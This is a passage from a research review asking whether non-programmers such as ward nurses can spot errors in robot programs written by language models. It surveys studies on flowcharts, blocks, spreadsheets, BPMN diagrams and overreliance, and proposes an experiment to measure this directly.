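Yet 18 of the 22 CoBlox programs had missing pieces. In ten of these, the arm hit the floor because the program moved it sideways without lifting it first. Programs made with the other tools also had missing pieces, in 14 of 23 and 16 of 22 cases. CoBlox users attempted more tasks, so they had more chances to leave something out. Still, Weintrop and colleagues had thought that readable instructions might help people notice a missing step, and concluded that they didn't. Nothing on the screen marked where "lift the arm" should have been, as with the delivery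 program's missing step for an unanswered question.

In *Block-based Programming for Two-Armed Robots* (2024), Fronchetti, Ritschel and colleagues tested a tool called Duplo on a real robot. Duplo shows a column of blocks for each arm and lines up the steps where the arms must work together. The 52 participants were mostly university students, and 21 had never programmed. The participants had up to 105 minutes to make the robot assemble three plastic parts.

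Using Duplo, 21 of 26 people finished the assembly, compared with 12 of 26 using a commercial tool for the same robot. Prior experience may have helped the Duplo group, since 12 of its members had worked with blocks before, versus 5 in the other group.

Duplo users ran their programs 37 times on average. During those runs, the robot hit its surroundings about 11 times per person and dropped objects about five times. Users got to a correct program by watching the robot fail and making changes until it worked, not by reading the program. That is reasonable for assembling plastic parts in a laboratory, but on a ward the purpose of the review is to avoid those failed runs. A high success rate with Duplo is therefore weak evidence of how many faults its users would have noticed beforehand.

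### A chart that factory staff already knew

None of these experiments used a flowchart or a behaviour tree. *Assessing industrial end-user programming of robotic production cells* is the nearest comparison. In this controlled experiment, injection-moulding specialists who were not programmers inspected and changed realistic programs for a robot, a moulding machine and other equipment.

One version of the programs used a language based on sequential function charts, which the specialists already knew. Such a chart looks much like a flowchart, with a machine's steps shown as boxes joined by lines and the conditions for moving on marked along the lines. The other version used a language based on Blockly, which was new to them. The specialists took about equally long to understand the programs in both languages.

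This result is encouraging for blocks, since the specialists needed no extra time for an unfamiliar notation. Its meaning for charts is less clear, because the specialists had experience reading them, which a nurse would not have, and because the result concerns speed rather than how often people were right. These non-programmers also had difficulty with several aspects of the work in the experiment.

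### From one trigger to a whole program

In Ritschel and colleagues' 2025 experiment, between 14% and 38% of people chose the wrong description, depending on the trigger and the form. Reading the diagram correctly is one of the four steps that a review depends on. If the other three each succeed 90% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, a review would stop between 45% and 63% of bad programs at these misreading rates.

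Longer programs give the reader more to misread. If *m* is the chance of misreading one condition, and a program contains *n* conditions of similar difficulty, then:

P(at least one misreading) = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

| Conditions in the program | If 14% misread each one | If 38% misread each one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 53% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 99% |

These figures are too pessimistic for simple programs. The triggers in the test were deliberately complex, and a condition like "Is there a person in the room?" is much easier to read, so *n* should count only the difficult conditions. A misreading also doesn't always let an error through. The reviewer may misread a part that is correct, or reject the program for a mistaken reason.

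The formula also holds only if misreadings are independent, and they probably are not. Sixteen of the 110 people in the experiment got both triggers wrong, about twice as many as independent mistakes would produce. Some people misread more than others, so if a hospital let every nurse approve programs, some nurses would probably read nearly every condition correctly while others would misread many.

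## Can non-experts find errors in programs they did not write?

Finding an error is harder than answering a comprehension question, because the question indicates which part of the program to look at. A nurse reviewing the delivery program has to decide what to check and compare it with what she wanted, without knowing whether there is an error. If the error is an omission, such as the missing time limit in error B, she has nothing on the screen to start from.

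### Reading what the program was meant to do

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had completed one programming course. In each of five tasks, the students read a plain-English description of a small program and wrote down what it should produce for three inputs. They then read code that a language model had written and wrote down what that code would produce. Students passed each part of a task only if all three answers were right. Across the 160 attempts, they passed 59% of the time when working from the description and 32.5% when working from the code. When students passed the description part, they still failed the code part 58% of the time.

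Half of the programs were faulty, and the students did significantly worse on those. According to its description, one program reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list, so "cat" and "dog" should become "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, which gives "dog" and "cat". A student who assumes that the code matches the description will answer "god" and "tac" for both versions. Of the 32 students, 29 repeated their answer from the description at least once when the code produced something else. The researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs, and only three students said afterwards that they had assumed it would work.

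Sixteen students saw code that they believed was wrong, but they couldn't predict what it would do. Recognizing that the code is wrong may be enough for a reviewer, since a nurse can send a program back without explaining the fault. However, six of the sixteen couldn't relate the bug to what the program was supposed to do.

Many students struggled with unfamiliar Python, which a flowchart in plain words would avoid. But even when a program is in plain words, people can still expect it to do something it doesn't. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) showed 153 people home-automation rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Half of the rules had bugs, which the researchers sorted into ten classes. For most classes, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it had a bug.

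One of these bugs is in the rule "If I come within 1 mile of a pizza shop, order me a pizza". Most readers probably picture one pizza, but the condition stays true while the person is near the shop, so the system keeps ordering. A nurse could miss the same kind of bug in a behaviour tree that checks its conditions at every tick, and the robot would announce the medicine over and over.

*Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) tested non-experts on a task closer to reviewing. In each of eight scenarios, they judged whether a set of rules would achieve a stated goal. Using "when" for momentary events and "while" for lasting states, instead of "if" for both, helped them understand the rules. There was also some evidence that they got better at identifying faulty rules after reading an explanation of how the system repeatedly checks its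 rules. A review tool could easily adopt both the wording and the explanation.

### Marketing staff checking an AI's analyses

The most direct test of non-programmers reviewing AI-written programs is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). Virk and Liu recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly. None had professional experience in programming or data science. They reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company.

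A language model wrote and ran the code for each analysis, then explained its methods and results in plain English. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations where they did not match the code. The participants saw only these explanations, so they had an accurate description of the code, but as text rather than a flowchart. Every analysis had at least one flaw.

The conditions favoured careful reviewing. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some could be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best reviewers each earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

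Even so, the participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

| Flaw in the analysis | Who noticed |
|---|---|
| It tested a single price, $1,000, when the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | 5 of 10 |
| It explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays | A minority |
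| It left out factors that would have helped to predict sales | Nobody |
| It never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before | Nobody |

Only the first flaw is visible in what the analysis did. The others are omissions, and Virk and Liu observed that, in general, people noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing elements. Lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain this, because anybody in marketing knows that holidays affect sales, and the participants raised many valid technical objections. They seem to have had trouble applying what they knew about marketing to an unfamiliar kind of text.

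Some objections were wrong. One participant wanted the analysis to use more data for testing a model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice. The survey included no flawless analyses, so it can't show how often participants would have rejected good work.

Virk and Liu then tested two changes on 18 new people. They divided each explanation into steps with headings, and for half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. The steps alone made a substantial difference for only one flaw, the single price.

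| Format | Noticed the single price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

This is the closest available evidence on whether a flowchart's boxes help non-programmers find errors, and it is weak. If steps made no difference, a gap as large as 8 of 9 against 5 of 10 would still occur about one time in seven (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test). Everyone in the second survey saw the steps, and 12 of the 18 noticed the flaw, which isn't far from half. Many of the alternatives were technical, which may have distracted some readers. Separate steps probably help people notice a step that looks wrong on first reading, but there is little sign that they help with subtler errors.

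On four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may make people think harder. The alternatives would be much simpler for a robot. A note beside the question at the pharmacy could list "give up after two minutes" as an alternative to "wait until somebody answers", and a nurse could choose between them without technical knowledge.

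A seven-box delivery program is also much easier to follow than a statistical model, so nurses may do better than these participants. The participants' failure to notice missing things is harder to attribute to the statistics, because people also overlook omissions in spreadsheets.

### Errors in other people's spreadsheets

People without programming training routinely write and check spreadsheets, which are a kind of program. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) counts nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total inspected spreadsheets for errors. On average, they found 60% of the errors. In the studies that Panko cites, programmers who inspect code alone find only 20% to 40%, which is why software companies inspect code in teams.

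*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports a similar detection rate for errors that people had made naturally, which might be easier or harder to find than planted ones. The inspectors knew only that their spreadsheet might or might not be correct, and they found 54 of 97 errors (56%). They found 48% of the errors that came from faulty planning rather than from slips in carrying out a sound plan.

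Detection rates vary widely between errors. Panko describes an experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Each of the seven hardest errors had a detection rate below 40%, and three of them had rates below 10%. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

These differences affect how much a second reviewer would help. If each reviewer has a chance *d* of finding an error, and they work independently, then:

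P(at least one of two reviewers finds it) = 1 − (1 − *d*)²

A second reviewer raises the chance of catching an error from 60% to 84% if 60% of people find it, but only from 10% to 19% if 10% of people do. A second nurse adds little when both nurses forget to consider that the pharmacy might not respond.

*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports detection rates close to 90% only for typing errors and wrong cell references in short formulas. Inspectors do far worse with faulty logic, slips in long formulas and omissions. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a 1999 inspection experiment in which people found omissions much less often than other errors.

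In Panko's example of how omissions arise, people had to calculate the cost of building a wall with a crew of two working three eight-hour days, and many forgot the number of workers, days or hours. A spreadsheet formula that multiplies hours by days by wages looks complete, so an inspector has to remember that there were two workers to see the fault.

### Business process diagrams

Diagrams of office procedures most closely resemble the nurse's flowchart. Many companies draw them in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a kind of flowchart with horizontal lanes that show who carries out each step. Managers and clerks who have never programmed read these diagrams too.

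Haisjackl, Soffer and colleagues (2016), in *How do humans inspect BPMN models*, asked 12 people to find the problems in two such diagrams, one with 13 steps and the other with 45. The readers were students, academics and professionals with at least two years' experience of process modelling. Some of the planted problems concerned only symbols or layout, but seven made the process itself wrong. The table counts one chance per reader to find each error, so three errors and 12 readers make 36 chances.

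| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Three absurd extra steps, such as "go for a smoke" | 33 of 36 (92%) |
| An odd extra step, "call Claudia" | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| A plausible extra step, "check stock market news" | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| A customer who may have to pay more than once, and two lanes with their labels swapped | 7 of 24 (29%) |

Readers were good at noticing a box that didn't belong but poor at noticing when ordinary-looking boxes combined to do the wrong thing. The step about stock market news misled one reader into thinking the whole process concerned shares, so she objected to the correct steps about materials. A nurse who sees "Room 8" might similarly assume that the patient has moved.

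The readers also found 87.5% of the errors at the ordinary decision and parallel-path symbols. But these errors broke the notation's rules, for example with paths that leave the process stuck, and software can detect most of them. Swapped branches break no rule, so this result is weak evidence of whether readers would find error A.

Along with real errors, the readers marked roughly three things per diagram that weren't problems, often because they misunderstood a symbol. Among those who read a diagram from start to finish, hardly anyone found anything new on a second pass. Two people instead went through the diagram once for each type of problem on a mental list. One of them found every pair of needlessly crossing lines, a problem only two other people mentioned. Crossing lines are harmless, but the same method might help readers find missing time limits.

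All 12 readers had training that the nurse lacks. *Don't overthink it* (Boutin, Davis and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 people who had never learned such a notation with 15 business analysts. After a few minutes of training, everyone judged 75 small diagrams of familiar processes, such as ordering fast food. A third of them were correct, a third used the notation wrongly, and a third had an error of meaning, such as steps in the wrong order.

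People were least likely to correctly diagnose errors of meaning. The analysts did no better overall than the novices and tended to report more nonexistent errors, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Lack of training may therefore matter little for a diagram of 8 to 13 elements, about the size of the delivery program. Boutin and colleagues report statistical effects but not detection rates, so it isn't clear how well either group did.

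People took longest to review the correct diagrams. A reader can stop at the first error but must check everything before deciding there are none. If most AI-written programs are correct, a conscientious nurse will spend most of her reviewing time finding no errors, which may affect whether she keeps reviewing carefully.

### Omissions with a written description to hand

Haisjackl and colleagues couldn't include missing steps among their planted errors, because their readers didn't know the businesses well enough to notice an omission. Tokdemir and Metin avoided this problem in *Understanding BPMN Through Defect Detection Process* by giving six first-year computing students a written account of how a travel agency handles bookings. The students compared the account with a diagram containing six errors.

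| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Two missing steps | 5 of 12 |
| Two missing flows of information | 5 of 12 |
| Two steps with the wrong label | 4 of 12 |

With a description to check the program against, the students found missing steps about as often as wrong ones. Tokdemir and Metin conclude that the missing items were harder to find, but their counts don't support this. Although a study of six students can't be conclusive, the result suggests that omissions are hard to find partly because reviewers usually have nothing to compare the program with. Even with the description, the students found only 14 of 36 errors (39%).

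The best evidence that a flowchart can help with omissions comes from accounting. In *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009) had 395 experienced auditors look for safeguards missing from a company's procedures, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment. Only some auditors received a flowchart of the procedure. Some received a form on which the company had already listed its safeguards, while others received a blank one.

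Auditors with a flowchart and a blank form found significantly more missing safeguards than any other group. Those who had the flowchart and the company's completed form did no better than auditors without a flowchart. Reading the completed form probably led them to think about the safeguards it listed instead of the missing ones. Bierstaker and colleagues recommend that auditors study the flowchart and finish their own evaluation before reading the company's.

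Auditors have training and experience in looking for what is missing, so a nurse may benefit less. But a review tool could easily copy the order of reading by showing her the flowchart before the language model's summary. It could also prompt her to list what might go wrong before displaying any reassurance.

### Errors A, B and C on the ward

These studies used different people, tasks and ways of counting, so we can't get a detection rate for the delivery program from them. But they give some idea of which of the program's errors the nurse is most likely to miss.

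The swapped branches in error A resemble the swapped lanes and the double payment, errors that trained readers found 29% of the time. The nurse has a smaller diagram than those readers had and knows the task better. Readers are good at noticing absurdities, and the result may seem absurd to her if she follows the arrow marked "person" to its end.

Error C, the wrong room number, is closer to a typing error in a short formula, the kind that spreadsheet inspectors find most easily. But it may be harder to notice because Room 8 is a real room. According to *Spreadsheet Errors*, proofreaders catch nearly 90% of misspellings that aren't words but only about 70% of those that form another word. Wrong labels can be even harder to catch. Only one of Tokdemir and Metin's six students noticed a step called "cancel invoice" that should have been "cancel bookings". Showing the nurse's original request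 next to the flowchart would let her compare "Room 3" with "Room 8", unless the software misheard the number and the written request contains the same mistake.

Error B is likely to be the hardest of the three, since the marketing staff missed comparable gaps in their own field despite a warning and a bonus. Showing the nurse her request wouldn't help, because she never mentioned silence in it. She would need a different text to compare the program with, such as a short list of common problems on a ward: nobody answers, the door is shut, the patient is elsewhere. She could then look for each problem in turn, as the reader with a mental list did for crossing lines, instead of having to think of it herself.

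## What have studies of AI-assisted robot programming measured?

Several research groups have watched non-experts use tools that write or help write robot programs. They mostly measured whether participants could produce a working program and how participants felt about the tool. None of the six studies below included planted errors for people to find, so none gives a detection rate.

In four of the tools, a language model writes the program or fills in its settings. Cocobo, by Ge and colleagues, shows the program as an editable flowchart next to a chat window. *Preparation of Personalized Medicines through Collaborative Robots* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2025) describes PRAISE, which lets pharmacists program a robot arm to mix ingredients, fill capsules and put them in containers. Users describe the job in a chat and then see it as three blocks with drop-down menus. An earlier prototype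 by two of the same researchers displayed programs in Google's Blockly. SHRIMP, by Schroder and colleagues, shows the plan for two robot arms as a series of boxes. Alchemist, by Karli and colleagues, has no diagram. Users get an explanation in the chat and a 3D preview of the robot, and the code stays hidden until they open it.

In Robo-Blocks, by Sato and colleagues, the language model only suggests a story, goals and hints, and users put the blocks together themselves. Tabula has no language model and builds a program from a spoken command and a route that the user draws on a map. *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied how people used Tabula.

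| Study | What people saw | People | What the researchers measured | Comparison | Seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues (Cocobo) | Flowchart and chat, with a robot for test runs | 16 | Usability, task completion, opinions | None | No |
| Gargioni and colleagues (PRAISE) | Three blocks and chat, no robot | 9 | User experience, difficulties, opinions | None | No |
| Schroder and colleagues (SHRIMP) | Plan as boxes, with a simulation and a robot | 35 | Sense of control, transparency, workload, usability, task success, time | The same tool with no plan, and with a plan people could not edit | No |
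| Sato and colleagues (Robo-Blocks) | Blocks and hints, with a simulation and a robot | 14 | Use of hints, usability, opinions | None | No |
| Karli and colleagues (Alchemist) | Chat, 3D preview and code, with a robot | 5 life scientists, 5 roboticists | Time, errors in the code, usability | Life scientists against roboticists | No |
| Stegner and colleagues (Tabula) | List of steps, no robot or simulation | 21 | Usability, behaviour, opinions | None | No |

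### Finishing a task with the robot at hand

The 16 people who tried Cocobo were between 16 and 30 years old and had limited programming experience. After a tutorial video and supervised practice, they programmed a robot to patrol an office after hours, guide visitors around an exhibition and take expected visitors to the right room. All 16 finished the three tasks, and 10 stayed within the 25-minute limit for each task.

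Participants could run their programs on the robot at any time, so the completion rate, like Duplo's, doesn't measure how many faults they found by reading. They also decided when each program was finished, since the instructions were to refine it until they were satisfied. Ge and colleagues don't report a separate check of the finished programs, so some may have contained faults that no test run had triggered.

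The instructions for the third task included a reminder to consider how the robot should handle an unknown visitor. The nurse gets no such reminder to consider what the robot should do if nobody at the pharmacy responds.

In interviews, 12 participants found the flowchart intuitive. Three found it hard to use without basic programming knowledge, and said that repeated content after an update made changes difficult to track. One praised the flowchart for showing the program's steps directly, but said of the updates, "I'm not sure where it made changes".

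### Usability scores and errors

Five of the six studies used the System Usability Scale. People rate ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The average scores were 72.3 for Cocobo, 73.9 for Robo-Blocks and 69.9 for Tabula. Alchemist averaged 56 among the life scientists and 68.5 among the roboticists. Ge and colleagues and Stegner and colleagues both describe their results as good, but Schroder and colleagues report below-average scores for every version of SHRIMP that they tested. A high score doesn't show that users caught errors, because someone who has just approved a faulty program may well agree with statements such as "I felt very confident using the system".

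Karli and colleagues also counted errors in the code, so the two measures can be compared. Their participants programmed a robot arm to pour beads from measuring cylinders into a beaker, as a safe stand-in for preparing a growth medium. These are the results for the five life scientists.

| Life scientist | Errors in the code | Time spent debugging | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 minutes | 72.5 |
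| 2 | 0 | None | 52.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 minute | 72.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 minutes | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 minutes | 70 |

The person whose code had no errors gave the second-lowest score. The lowest score came from someone whose code had five errors, but the robot had also knocked things over because its vision and motion planning failed. One of the roboticists also had five errors but gave the tool 72.5, so a respectable score can go with faulty code. Ten people are too few to establish how errors and scores are related.

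All four life scientists who had errors to correct did so by giving the model more instructions, and only one opened the code editor. The study recorded the number of errors and the time people spent debugging, but not how many of the errors people noticed before the robot moved.

### A check with nothing to find

The PRAISE study comes closest to the nurse's situation in one respect, because its participants knew the work the robot would do. Six of the nine were pharmacists, two were PhD students, and one was a nurse assistant in a pharmacy. Gargioni and colleagues observed them over video calls, with no robot connected.

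In two of the five tasks, participants had to check the model's work. They first described a preparation in the chat and had to confirm the model's summary if it was right. The three blocks then appeared, and participants had to check all the details before changing some, such as the mixing time.

However, the researchers had not planted a wrong value in the summary or the blocks, and they report that the model did not make anything up. With no errors to find, participants who only glanced at the blocks would have done as well as those who compared every value with the task sheet, and a detection rate cannot be calculated.

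Three participants accidentally created something like a test of false alarms. They had named their own stirring action "Mixing", and were puzzled when the model replied that it would use the Mixing action for the Mixing step. They checked the panel that showed the preparation so far, and one then said, "it is actually right. I messed up." The panel seems to have kept them from rejecting a correct program. No participant had to notice a wrong container that looked reasonable, which is a different task.

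Gargioni and colleagues argue that the blocks let users find and correct the model's mistakes, but they report no direct evidence of this. Participants gave the tool 2.11 for dependability on a questionnaire with a scale from −3 to +3, but none of them had seen how it behaves when the model gets a setting wrong. The claim is still plausible because the display is so simple. Every preparation has the same three steps in the same order, so the model cannot swap two branches, and users only have to check the settings.

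In the Robo-Blocks study, four of the 14 novices could not program one of their tasks because GPT-4o's hint relied on something the robot could not do, such as setting an hourly alarm. They found out because the tool had no matching block, some only after searching through all the menus. Robo-Blocks left out the robot's sensors, so the study offers no evidence about decisions like "Is there a person in the room?"

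### The same tool with and without a plan

Schroder and colleagues' study came closest to testing people with and without a diagram. Its 35 participants ranged in age from 18 to over 65. Each was assigned one kitchen task: laying a table, pouring two cups into a bowl, or clearing everything into a box. They did the task once with each of three versions of SHRIMP, in an order that varied between people.

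One version showed no plan, and people could change the robot's behaviour only by rewording their request. Another showed the main steps but did not let people open or edit them. The full version let people open each step, play it back in the simulation and change its settings. GPT-5.1 wrote the plans.

Compared with no plan, the full version raised the average rating for control from 3.15 to 3.50 out of 5, and for transparency from 4.34 to 4.77 out of 7. Both differences were statistically significant but modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. The version that only displayed the main steps did not differ significantly from the other two on either rating. Task success, which the researchers scored from 0 to 3, did not differ significantly between versions.

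The transparency score records how well people felt they understood the robot. They rated statements such as "It is clear to me what the robot does", but did not have to predict what it would do. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. Their results don't quite establish this, because the full version did not score significantly higher than the one that only displayed the plan.

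Seeing a plan may still help people find errors. Everybody could watch a simulation, so a fault that someone missed in the plan would probably have shown up there. Software had also corrected some faulty grasps and likely collisions before people saw the plan. The display-only version named the arm and the object for each step but not where the object would go. To lay the table correctly, the robot had to put the cup within 10 centimetres of the bowl, on the upper left, and nobody could have checked that from the boxes.

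### Judging a program from its steps alone

Tabula's users had neither a robot nor a simulation, so they had to judge their programs by reading them. *Sketching Robot Programs On the Fly* (2023) describes how the tool works. A user might say "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draw a route from the garage to the kitchen. The software matches the words to the robot's commands and searches for a short series of actions that fits the route. It adds a step for picking up the groceries first and chooses the kitchen cabinets as the place to put them. Like a language model, it fills in what the user didn't specify, and the user can see how by reading the list of steps.

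Stegner and colleagues gave 21 people, 12 of whom had programmed before, 26 minutes of tutorial videos and then four programming tasks. After reading the steps, six people wanted to redo or revise their programs, and one described a result as "obviously" wrong. People can therefore find at least some faults by reading a plain list, without watching the robot.

The results don't include the number of faulty programs that people accepted, which is needed to calculate the detection rate. If six people noticed a fault, the rate would be 75% if eight people had a faulty program, but 29% if all 21 did.

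Reading the steps also led some participants to question the software's assumptions. Eight doubted that the software had enough information to add objects and actions by itself. One said that if the program assumed there was a container, the user was responsible for making sure it was there. Stegner and colleagues recommend labelling which steps came from the user and which the software added. In the correct delivery program, such a label would draw the nurse's attention to the two-minute limit, which she never asked for. It would not help with error B, because the limit is missing and there is nothing to label.

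### A place to point, ask and repair

Designers want diagrams to help users understand and change programs as well as find errors. In Cocobo, users can select a box in the flowchart, read an explanation of what it does and ask for a change to that step. One participant preferred the flowchart for inserting an action and the chat for adjusting the overall flow. All 16 participants agreed that the flowchart and chat complemented each other, although only four used the feature for asking about selected boxes.

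Users made about seven revisions on average with the full version of SHRIMP, which let them edit the plan, compared with fewer than four with no plan. Twenty-two of the 35 users said that the full version's features gave them more control. One found it much easier to enter a value for an object's position than to describe the position in words. Another liked the list of movements because it helped them describe a particular step in the next request. The full version had a higher average workload score than the display-only version (38 versus 30), and the additional revisions did not significantly improve task success.

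An experiment that only let people approve or reject programs would miss these uses of a diagram. Suppose the nurse looks at the question about the medicine and wonders how long the robot will wait. She can tap the box and ask, and the answer may reveal error B even if she hadn't noticed anything wrong. The conversation may also help her decide what she wants, such as whether the robot should stop if it meets the patient in the hallway. But she needs correct answers, and in Cocobo the answers come from the same model that wrote the program.

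### The missing experiment

A brief search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how many errors people find in AI-written robot programs with and without a diagram, though a wider search might find one. Kim and colleagues compared how well different automatic checks detect safety-critical errors, but they did not compare displays for human reviewers.

A simple experiment could test whether flowcharts help non-experts catch errors. Researchers could give participants a set of requests and a program for each, some correct and some with errors added on purpose. One group would see each program as a flowchart and the other as a numbered list in plain English, and neither group could run the programs. The researchers would count the errors people caught and the correct programs they rejected. To include the benefits designers have in mind, they could also let people ask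 questions and make changes, then check whether the final programs were correct.

It would need more people than any of these six studies had. Suppose that reviewers catch 40% of faulty programs with a list and 60% with a flowchart, and that each person reviews one faulty program. These rates are invented. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people is:

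people per group = 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

That makes almost 190 people in total, or fewer if each person reviews several programs. Researchers could also use the model's own mistakes instead of planting errors, but as models improve, they would have to collect more programs to get enough faulty ones.

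## Does a clear diagram make people approve without checking?

A flowchart may help people check a program, or it may only reassure them. The nurse might follow the arrows, recognise every box and press "approve" without comparing the program with what she wanted. People can also prefer graphs they read less well, so liking a diagram doesn't show that someone has checked it.

A diagram can improve *discrimination*, the ability to tell faulty programs from correct ones. It can also make people more willing to approve any program, and both effects can occur together.

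### One hundred programs reviewed in three ways

In this invented example, a language model writes 100 delivery programs, 20 of them faulty.

| Review | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs rejected | Programs approved | Faulty programs among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12 | 16 | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Diagram that only raises approval | 9 | 8 | 83 | 11 (13%) |
| Diagram that improves discrimination | 16 | 16 | 68 | 4 (6%) |

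The diagram that only raises approval would probably be popular, because reviewers using it send back half as many correct programs. But they also let three more faulty programs onto the ward than they do with the text. Reviewers may feel equally confident in all three cases.

Psychologists measure discrimination separately from readiness to approve with a quantity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

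Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A person who guesses has a d′ of zero, however often they approve. In the example, d′ is about 1.1 for the text, 1.2 for the diagram that only raises approval and 1.7 for the diagram that improves discrimination. The first two values are nearly the same, although reviewers approve more often with the diagram than with the text.

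The share of faulty programs among those approved also depends on how many were faulty to begin with. If *f* is that starting share, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then:

faulty share of approvals = *f*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

If a better model wrote only 2 faulty programs in 100, about 1% of the programs approved by the reviewer who reads text would be faulty. But she would reject roughly 16 correct programs for every faulty one she caught. After a few weeks, she would have good reason to approve programs more readily, and would then miss more of the remaining faults.

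People do adjust to the errors they have seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 US adults bid to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen the tool fail once in ten attempts and 21 cents among those who had seen it fail five times. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, not to approve its work, but a reviewer's trust probably rises similarly when the software keeps being right.

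### Programmers judging AI-written checks

The clearest recent evidence of misplaced confidence comes from programmers reading text. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 people who knew Python, about two thirds of them professional developers. An *assertion* is a line of code that checks whether something is true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. For the delivery robot, an assertion might check that the medicine ends up either with the patient or at the pharmacy.

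Each programmer saw ten short programs. Every program came with an English description and an assertion written by an older OpenAI model, and the programmer had to decide whether the assertion was correct. The programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was just as high when their judgments were wrong.

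They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they were not just guessing. But they were poor at telling the two apart (d′ is about 0.6) and leaned towards approval. At those rates, a reviewer of the 100 delivery programs would approve about 10 faulty ones and 59 correct ones. The faulty share would fall only from 20% of all the programs to 15% of those approved.

The most lopsided case was a program that had to list the items two lists share, without repeats. The programmers were right 92% of the time about the correct assertion and 10% of the time about the incorrect one, which went wrong if an item appeared twice in the first list. Across the experiment, they took an average of 123 seconds to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to mistakenly accept one.

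Most of the assertions also came with a plain-English comment. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others were too strict, too loose or wrong. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones gave no significant benefit over no comment. Participants were less accurate with comments that left out a condition than with exact ones. Compared with no comment, these incomplete comments raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, while accuracy was 54% rather than 63%. The accuracy difference is only suggestive, but the added confidence clearly didn't come with better accuracy.

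A flowchart label that reads "Medicine loaded?" but omits the two-minute limit is incomplete in the same way. It is unknown whether the label would have the same effect on a nurse, because the experiment used no diagrams and all its participants were programmers.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When these programmers relied on a hunch, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. They did better when they could compare an assertion with the description part by part. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually thought of a counterexample, but mostly to confirm a suspicion, so a nurse who suspects nothing may never look for one.

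In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of overconfidence. Programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves soon find out if they don't understand it, because they get stuck. Reviewers can approve a change without getting stuck. Spinellis connects this with the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something like a sewing machine works. The essay is an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the nurse's position well, since she can press "approve" without explaining anything.

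### Reasons for an answer, and reasons against it

*Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, because the person checked too little. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. In the invented example, that share is 40% for the text, 55% for the diagram that only raises approval, and 20% for the diagram that improves discrimination.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The study had five groups of 25 people, and three of the groups show the main pattern.

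| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer with reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer with reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

One-sided reasons made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Acceptance of right answers rose more, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was wrong. If the same happened with robot programs on a ward, a smaller share of the approved programs would be faulty, but more faulty programs would run.

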